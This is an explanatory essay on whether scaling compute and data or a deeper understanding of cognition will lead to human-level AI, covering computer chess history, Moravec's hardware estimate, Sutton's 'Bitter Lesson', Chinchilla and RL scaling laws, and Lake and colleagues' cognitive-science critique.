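# Scaling versus Understanding as Routes to Human-Level AI

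## What the dispute is about and where it began

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to build it. Some think general learning methods will get there with enough computation, without anyone first working out how thinking works. Others think the field still lacks some understanding of cognition or learning that bigger machines will not provide. The disagreement is nearly as old as the field, and a great deal of money now depends on it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several prominent researchers who have left large AI companies to build something else.

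Human-level AI is loosely defined. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described the ultimate aim in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as programs that "can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". Read strictly, that includes driving and housework as well as algebra. Many people who use the term today have in mind only work that a person can do at a computer.

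### How a large language model is made

Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An LLM converts text to numbers, passes them through layers of connected units, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The strengths of the connections are the model's parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Almost all current LLMs use the transformer, a design that a Google team introduced in 2017, in which the network repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word based on the surrounding words.

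Training sets the parameters automatically, starting from random values. In pre-training, the first and broadest phase, the model receives a stretch of text and guesses the next word. The training procedure compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the parameters to make the next guess slightly better. BYU-Idaho's *How Large Language Models Are Trained* puts the number of repetitions in the billions. The procedure includes no explicit instruction in grammar, geography or logic, so if a model learns any of these, it is because they help to predict text. For a leading model, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

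A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well rephrase a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore add a phase of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which outputs that earn a reward become more likely. Around 2022, OpenAI took its rewards from a second model that predicted how people would rate each response. Developers now also use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code or mathematical proofs, and Transformer credits this kind of RL with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding.

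Developers can also use computation later, when the model answers. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle as an example: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? A model without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean, and chose the coffee bean.

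Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, though the word can also refer to the hardware. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the figure for the models that use the most compute has grown about fivefold a year. Scaling means improving AI with more compute, more data and larger models while the methods stay broadly the same. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to how prediction error falls as these inputs grow. It has become less clear what counts as scaling. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from the later training phases and from extra compute used when the model answers, and less from model size alone. This shift could reasonably be called either scaling or a change of method.

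Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmarks are useful because everyone runs the same tasks, but if the questions appear in the training data, as they easily can, a high score may reflect memorization. Even without this problem, benchmarks test systems under controlled conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that such results often overstate how useful a system will be in ordinary work.

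### Two senses of "understanding"

Much confusion in this debate comes from using the word "understanding" for two separate questions, whether researchers understand cognition and whether machines understand what they process.

Popescu-Belis (2026) raises the first of them in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*. Someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, and someone who can build a mechanical calculator understands how to do arithmetic, but Popescu-Belis thinks that someone who can build a chatbot does not understand how human language works. Young children hear at most a few thousand words a day and learn by talking with other people, while the largest LLMs train on about as much text as the largest public libraries hold. The transformer has little in common with the brain beyond the idea of connected units. The builders have not gained much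 insight either, since as the models get better at using language, their makers seem less able to explain how that is possible.

The second question, whether the machine understands, has no agreed test because understanding has no agreed definition. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's proposal that understanding is causal knowledge of concepts and the relations between them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. It says that LLMs have rich internal representations and considerable powers of abstraction but lack the human kind of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the network's internals, and holds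 that a model has the most demanding form of understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them. In what follows, machine understanding means roughly the functional kind, which is having concepts that one can apply correctly in new situations.

Either kind of understanding can occur without the other. Chatbots are the obvious case of a machine that has at least some functional understanding although its makers have no worked-out theory of language or thought. For the reverse case one has to go back to 1974 and MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. Its designers interviewed doctors and turned what they heard into hundreds of if-then rules, so that people could follow the reasoning behind every conclusion. Within its limits, McCarthy reports, MYCIN did better than medical students and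 practising doctors. But its stock of concepts covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and had no place for patients, hospitals, death, recovery or events that happen in time. The people had an explicit account of this piece of expert reasoning. The program had no notion of what it is to be ill. (One narrow skill is a long way from cognition in general, of course, and nobody has had an explicit account of that.)

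Two popular arguments therefore fail as they stand. Even if LLMs don't really understand anything, it doesn't follow that researchers must study the mind. The fact that engineers built LLMs without a theory of the mind also doesn't settle whether LLMs understand.

### Rules and networks

MYCIN belonged to symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge down as explicit statements and rules for a program to manipulate. Its rival, connectionism, goes back to the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By the early 1970s hand-written rules were the dominant approach. Their weakness was that people had to supply all the knowledge, and experts cannot put everything they know into words. Language technology shows how rules lost ground. Early translation systems analysed a sentence's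 grammar and meaning step by step, which was expensive and produced modest results. From the 1990s, programs that simply counted word sequences in large collections of text performed better, and neural networks later outperformed those programs. A team leader reportedly remarked in the 1980s, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." The computer scientist Rich Sutton later drew a general moral from such episodes in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which advocates of scaling rely on heavily.

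### The chess story

The same argument had already played out in chess, where early hopes were high. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play the game, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He suggested that a solution would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In 1973 Simon and a colleague wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. By then the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists had used to learn much about heredity in general.

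Shannon saw that no machine could examine every possible line of play in chess. A typical game runs to 84 single moves, with about 38 legal choices at each, which makes more than 10<sup>130</sup> possible lines. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes the two kinds of program Shannon proposed instead. A "Type A" program looks at every move, but only a limited number of moves ahead. A "Type B" program imitates a strong player and looks only at the promising moves. Shannon much preferred Type B and expected Type A to be slow and weak.

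Type A uses a procedure called minimax. The program lists the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on down to a chosen depth. It scores each final position, for example by adding up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen 9. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to scores of +3 or −5 for White; after the second, to +1 or 0. Black would choose −5 after the first move and 0 after the second, so White should play the second. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. If the program examines the second move first and finds that it guarantees 0, it can reject the first move as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, without examining Black's remaining replies.

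Only the scoring requires knowledge of chess, and the rest is mechanical, so the same program played better on every faster computer. Ensmenger argues that this was a major reason minimax prevailed, because people who worked on it could show measurable progress every year in a field that had little. After a minimax program won the first computer championships of the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B. At the 1980 world championship, Belle, a machine with special chess circuitry that examined 160,000 positions a second, tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and then won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* describes that game as perhaps the best evidence to date that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, and adds that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept the idea.

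In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. It ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 16 purpose-built chess chips per node, and examined about 200 million positions a second on average. It combined this search with a lot of hand-tuned human knowledge about what makes a position good, so people are not quite right when they cite it, as they often do, as a triumph of pure calculation. Its designers set out to put every scoring rule in the chess books onto the chip. They also added rules against the known weaknesses of computer play and left room for more as new weaknesses appeared, but Deep Blue did not contain a theory of how people choose moves.

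McCarthy had complained about that absence well before the match. A draft by McCarthy (1989) describes chess programming as having become more of a sport and a business than a science. A few weeks after Kasparov's defeat, in *AI as Sport* (1997), he compared the field to what genetics would be if everyone in it since 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

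McCarthy had in mind specific human methods that chess programs had dropped or lacked. Early programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, as people do. Programmers dropped this from about 1969 because the programs sometimes threw out good moves and played better without it. (McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did some of this deep in its search.) An early Soviet program could dismiss a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but this method was also dropped. People also divide a board into regions, analyse each, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 32 squares wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

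McCarthy accepted that fast search won games, but he argued that when a computer needs vastly more computation than a person to do the same task, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. That seems fair, and Ensmenger likewise concludes that computer chess yielded few fundamental insights. But McCarthy's point is much weaker than the claim that nobody can build the machine without that understanding. He came close to the stronger claim when he discussed Go, a board game with up to 361 possible moves in a position. Programs played it badly, and he held that they would have to divide the board into parts, which nobody knew how to make a computer do well. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both Go and chess by playing against itself, and nobody had programmed it to divide the board. Its network may have learned to do something similar on its own, which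 would bear on the machine's understanding, but the researchers did not need to know whether it had in order to build it.

### Four positions

Both sides can therefore cite chess as support, and four positions have grown out of such arguments. The first is that scaling is enough. Samuel Albanie, a computer-vision researcher, calls this the "Compute Theory of Everything" in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026). His own carefully designed systems lost out in 2021 to a simpler one with far more training compute. He traces the theory to a 1976 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The second position is that the structure of cognition must be built in. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, wants to join language models to explicit, symbolic concepts that a system can keep revising after training.

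A third group accepts neural networks but thinks they need a new way of learning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, instead of predicting the next word. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, wants systems to learn from their own experience without imitating human data.

The fourth position is that the field should be more self-critical, whichever route is right. Someone who expects scaling to succeed can still think its supporters don't test their own views hard enough, and someone who rejects scaling can think the same of its critics. In a similar spirit, McCarthy wanted computer chess tournaments to admit only programs that ran under severe limits on computation, so that a win would have to come from a better idea.

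## The case that scaling is enough

People who think scaling is enough claim that the field already has learning methods general enough for the job, and that today's systems mostly need more computation, more data and longer training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much. On this view, researchers can build human-level AI before they have a theory of cognition. The "Believer", one of two invented debaters in Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), compares the situation to the steam engine, which people built about a century before they fully understood thermodynamics.

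### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The oldest version of the case is about hardware. Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that AI was short of computing power, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) he estimated how much it would take to match the brain. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists know fairly well what it does. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

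Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, whose chess chips he rated at 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, which is consistent with the estimate if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Moravec called that plausible. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and assuming one three-hundredth instead would have supported an estimate ten times as high.

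Errors of this size matter less when computing power grows quickly. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounts raising his estimate from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> and then to 10<sup>14</sup>, the last time because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. But he thought computers were doubling in power every year by the late 1990s, and at that rate a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years.

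He also attributed AI's poor record to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions a second, which he considered barely insect level. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, and programs began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Text-reading software of the late 1980s had relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but its successors, running on machines ten times faster, learned unusual typefaces from examples.

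McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, was not persuaded. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in computing power. But he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billionfold increase, and he used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough.

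The objection is good because Moravec's figure assumes an efficient program that does what the brain does. If we crudely count one instruction as one arithmetic operation, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take a brain working at Moravec's estimated speed about 30,000 years. Computing power on that scale has not been enough without the right program. But the programs that have come closest to doing what the brain does learn from enormous amounts of data, and nobody could have run them in 1976.

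### The bitter lesson

Moravec's argument doesn't specify which programs to write. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers an answer based on 70 years of AI research. The cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as if they will always have the computer they have now. With a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available, which favours programs that can use it.

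Sutton's first example is chess, where Deep Blue's deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. Twenty years later the same thing happened in Go. Researchers had worked hard to use knowledge of Go to avoid search, and Sutton considers that work irrelevant or worse once programs searched at scale and learned which positions were good by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges or cylinders. Modern networks learn what to look for, with only a few built-in assumptions, such as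 convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image.

Sutton sees one pattern in all of these. Researchers build in their own knowledge, which is personally satisfying and helps at first. Later it stops helping and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search, which generates and compares many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program from data or experience. He singles out these two methods because they seem to keep benefiting from more computation without limit. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", and concludes that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write in by hand and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering such contents.

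Sutton's comparison between kinds of method has held up well. A 2026 commentary at Econlib adds language models to his examples, since they too outperformed systems built on hand-written rules. But Sutton chose the cases himself, and his essay doesn't count the fields where faster computers brought little progress. Deep Blue also contained more hand-tuned chess knowledge than he suggests, and convolution is itself a human idea about images.

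The more serious limit of Sutton's argument is that computation helps only once someone finds a way to use it. He writes that massive computation succeeded when "a means was found to put it to good use". *The Bitter Lesson* is good advice about what kind of idea to look for, but a reader can accept all of it and still believe that the decisive learning method is missing. Sutton himself doesn't think LLMs are the answer.

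### What the scaling law predicts

The modern case has something that Moravec and Sutton lacked, which is a formula that engineers can test. In 2020 researchers showed that a language model's error falls smoothly as the model grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this law:

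L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N<sup>a</sup> is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the loss added by finite training. A, B, a and b are constants estimated by the fit.

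The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for size is 0.083 and the penalty for data is 0.163, which makes the loss 1.94. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten increases the computation a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to 1.81. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%. At the floor, where the loss equals E, it would be 18%.

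Supporters would point out that the hundredfold increase has halved the removable part of the loss, which is the part above the floor, even though the overall improvement looks small for such an increase. Another hundredfold increase would halve the removable part again.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula, with its original constants, fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

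| | Floor | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times each | Cut in the part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants of 2022 | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 50% |
| Re-estimate of 2024 | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 56% |

The new constants give about the same return on scaling as the old ones, or a slightly better one. But they put the floor, the loss that no model of any size could beat, at 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03. The old constants predict a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, which is just below that floor. The law is therefore a good guide to the gain from the next increase in scale, but its estimate of the lowest achievable loss is unreliable.

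Scaling laws have also been useful in engineering. The 2020 work recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion, but Chinchilla was trained with the same compute on four times the data and performed clearly better. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), this ratio hardly changes with the amount of compute because the exponents for model size and data are nearly equal. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained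 for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

### Loss and abilities

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. It doesn't predict how well the model will do arithmetic, plan or perform any other task a person might want done. Loss and performance on a particular task can be only loosely connected, as Chinchilla shows. It predicted text better than Gopher in every collection on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared them, including one of mathematics. On a benchmark of exam questions, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in high-school biology (80% versus 71%) but lower in college mathematics (32% versus 37%) and formal logic (33% versus 36%). Some of these differences may be due to chance, but no one could have predicted them from the loss alone.

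People have also misjudged the connection by being too pessimistic. The "Skeptic" in Patel's debate used scaling curves to argue that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take about 10<sup>35</sup> operations. Today's training runs are less than a millionth of that size, yet *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI system that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

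Researchers can avoid this problem by relating compute directly to test scores instead of to loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. It estimates roughly the best score that developers reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checks the estimates against later models. The estimates held on four of the six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising for the same pre-training compute, so something other than the amount of pre-training was improving the models. The likely cause is the training that follows pre-training.

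### Amodei's seven factors

Amodei's version of the scaling hypothesis has room for that. He dates it to a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in the interview with Patel he listed seven things that matter:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal through RL
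6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, meaning techniques that keep the numbers in a huge calculation stable.

Only the first of these is computation. The fifth is broad, since almost any successful new way of training could count as a better objective. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, which limits how much support it gets from Amodei's remark that he has seen little that conflicts with it. The hypothesis does rule out the view that progress will depend on a separate, hand-designed mechanism for reasoning, of the kind people were trying to build in 2017.

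Amodei's evidence for breadth of data is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As he recalls it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text, much of it fan fiction, and did not carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. He expects RL to repeat this as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. (He grants that models need far more data than people do, and calls it a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter.)

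### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Amodei also said that RL now scales as pre-training did. Performance rises log-linearly with training, so every tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points, and he said that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. A scaling law for RL had been made public four months earlier, although Patel had just remarked that there was none.

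Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on the question. Their curve is S-shaped. With the symbols renamed to avoid a clash with the earlier law, it is:

P = P<sub>0</sub> + (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>half</sub>/C)<sup>s</sup>)

P is the share of problems that the model solves after C units of RL compute, P<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start, and P<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling. C<sub>half</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. If s is 2, about what they measured for their best recipe, the model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of C<sub>half</sub> and 90% at three times C<sub>half</sub>. Any compute beyond that can add only the remaining 10%.

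The curve predicts well. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, then continued the run to 100,000, and the result was close to the forecast. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. Other recipes had lower ceilings, and some that looked better in short runs turned out worse in long ones. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in one part of the network raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. The gains from scaling RL therefore run out for a fixed model, dataset and recipe, and developers get further by changing one of the three.

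Amodei's straight line is consistent with an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the log-linear form for this reason, as a good approximation until the gains level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both curves to two training runs, then continued each run to nearly twice the compute. Over the range used for fitting, the curves were often hard to tell apart. Beyond it, the run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. A company that sees log-linear gains, as Meta also reported for its Muse Spark model, therefore can't tell from the line alone how far away the ceiling is.

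Log-linear gains also occur in reinforcement learning outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess, rose log-linearly with compute, which allowed forecasts for up to 100 times more compute. The raw reward was not smooth enough for such forecasts, so the regularity depends partly on the choice of measure.

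The most helpful result for the scaling case may be one that links pre-training to reinforcement learning (RL). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that models with lower pre-training loss reach better results after the same amount of RL, and that this relationship becomes more regular as RL compute increases. Pre-training loss therefore seems to help predict how much a model can gain from further training, though it doesn't predict which abilities the model will have.

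It is less clear whether the gains spread to other tasks. Khatri and colleagues mostly tested on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues tested more widely and got mixed results. On many other tasks, the same mathematics training improved one of two models and made the other worse. Training often raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, which may mean that the model was using fewer methods. On a planning task that one model almost always failed before training, its success rate rose from 4% to 10% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. These results show that gains don't always transfer, but they come from small models and narrow training, so they don't refute Amodei's expectation about broad training.

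### From past gains to human level

Genewein and colleagues point to faster gains on many benchmarks, including some where models are now close to the maximum score, as a sign that AI abilities have recently grown faster than linearly. To forecast progress, they favour benchmark stitching, which combines results from different models and benchmarks. But all such trends track scores over periods when compute, data and methods were all changing, so a steady rise could come from scaling or from a steady supply of new ideas.

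Such trends will lead to human-level AI only if they continue and produce the abilities still missing. There is strong evidence that they have continued so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the relationship between compute and performance has held while models grew a millionfold, though it calls scaling laws empirical regularities and not guarantees. Patel notes that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. But further gains require far more compute. If each halving of the removable loss takes a hundred times more compute, three halvings take a million times more. That would take between eight and nine years at the recent growth of about fivefold a year, and spending can't grow at this rate indefinitely. Data must grow too. The 2022 analysis implies training a model of 10 trillion parameters on about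 290 trillion tokens. Genewein and colleagues think that systems may get around a data shortage by generating their own data through RL and interaction with the world, but they also think it possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

The second assumption is harder to test, because the curves describe averages and human-level AI has to match people across most tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions GPT-4.5, which improved as the scaling laws predicted but was discontinued by OpenAI anyway. Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scale steadily raises a system's average quality, while surprising errors persist in the gaps between the things it knows. The model shows that a rising average is compatible with lasting weak spots, but it is theoretical, and real systems may behave differently.

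Patel's Believer, who defends scaling, reasonably replies that a model has to learn biology to predict the next paragraph of a biology book really well, so pushing the loss towards its floor forces the model to learn whatever the text depends on. The Believer also asks why a hard limit should lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when models have already passed so many supposed limits. This gives the sceptic some reason to say where the barrier is and why. But evidence about particular abilities is still necessary, because a model's average loss could be very close to the floor while the model still lacks an ability that rarely affects the next word.

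Amodei shares this doubt to a small degree. He gives a 90% chance that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" will arrive within ten years. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to wars and other disruptions, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. RL has no simple reward for these tasks. He told Patel he is almost sure that AI will master them anyway, because models already carry over a good deal of what they learn from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. The published RL curves can't confirm this, because they come almost entirely from tasks whose answers a program can check.

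## The case that the structure of cognition must be built in

Patel's Believer asks sceptics to say where the barrier is. Some cognitive scientists had already done so. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues listed what people bring to a new task and argued that the neural networks of the time lacked most of it.

Lake and colleagues contrast two kinds of learning. A system that recognises patterns finds features that correlate with a label or a reward, while a system that builds models works out what causes what, and can then explain what it sees, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. People do both, but Lake and colleagues think model-building is the core of human intelligence.

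### Two hours against 924

Their best-known example is Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player hops between drifting ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo, and has to get inside it before time runs out while avoiding the water and a bear. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned by RL from the screen pixels and the score, reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but not on Frostbite. The table compares the DQN and an improved version with a professional gamer.

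| Player | Hours of play | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | about 2 | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 | 46% |

Random button-pressing scores about 1.5%. With more training, the improved version reached 83%, and another reached 96%. Two of the researchers both scored above the professional's average after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practising for at most 20 minutes.

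People can also switch goals immediately. Lake and colleagues suggest trying for the lowest possible score, beating a friend but only just, or touching every ice floe exactly once. Anyone who understands the game can attempt these without more practice, whereas the DQN would need retraining, because it learned little beyond which actions raise the score. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows the DQN's lack of understanding better than its long training time does, because a slow learner could still end up with a good model of the game, which the DQN apparently didn't.

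### What people bring to the game

Intuitive physics is a set of expectations about how objects behave. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to go on existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. One hypothesis is that people construct a rough mental scene with masses and forces and simulate what happens next, something like the physics software in a video game. Models of this kind closely match adults' guesses about whether a tower of blocks will fall, and can also handle towers with some blocks made of lead or glued to the table. Facebook researchers trained a network called PhysNet on between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes, and it matched people at judging whether real towers in photographs would fall. But it could answer only that question, and only for towers of two to four cubes.

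Intuitive psychology is the expectation that other people have goals and beliefs. Suppose Ann walks towards a box and Bob steps in the way. Bob seems to be hindering her. But if the box contains something harmful and Ann doesn't know it, Bob is helping. If she knows and wants it anyway, he is being paternalistic. A list of visual cues would need a new exception for each variation, but a model of what Ann and Bob want and believe covers them all. In Frostbite, a newcomer who sees an expert avoid the birds can infer, without touching one, that they are dangerous.

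The other ingredients concern how people learn. Compositionality means making new ideas out of known parts, and a causal model represents how something came about. Handwriting involves both, because a letter is a set of pen strokes drawn in some order. People who see a single example of an unfamiliar letter can recognise other copies, write their own, split the letter into strokes and invent similar letters. Networks trained on the standard set of digit images, which has 6,000 of each digit, read digits about as well as people do but don't acquire the other skills.

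One reviewer of the paper complained that the Frostbite comparison was unfair, since the gamer had a lifetime of experience and the DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from nothing. Their argument is about what ingredients a learner should have by the time it starts playing Frostbite, and they took no position on whether those ingredients are innate or learned.

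### Learned or installed

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind took up that open question in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They accepted the list of ingredients but wanted systems to learn their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible. They argued that physics and psychology are unusually easy to build in because each has a mature science behind it, and that nobody could write a comparable model of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

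They also pointed out that installed knowledge has a hidden drawback. Lake and colleagues' program learned a new character from one example because its designers, who had years of experience with handwriting, built in knowledge of strokes. A rival network needed a lot of prior training on other characters to do something similar, but it also worked, unchanged, on pictures of faces, which are not made of strokes.

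Both groups accept some built-in knowledge, but they disagree about how specific it should be. Botvinick and colleagues are willing to build in very general assumptions, such as that a scene consists of objects and relations between them. A network with that assumption learned to predict physical systems, even with numbers of objects it had not seen in training. Botvinick and colleagues thought the two sides might be slowly converging.

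Later evidence supports their reply. In 2016 Lake and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied deep networks to scenes that call for intuitive psychology. LLMs have no hand-made component for it, yet in one study that Bakshi (2026) reviews in *What General Intelligence Requires*, GPT-4, now an old model, matched or beat people on most tasks in a broad battery of tests about what others believe and intend. In another, performance fell substantially when researchers reworded the tasks to make them harder, which leaves some doubt about whether the models had the concepts or something more brittle. But that result doesn't show that programmers would have done better by building the concepts in. Some of the lessons may even be for cognitive scientists, whom *What cognitive science can learn from AI* urges to take more account of the scale and richness of a learner's experience.

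### Skill and the price of skill

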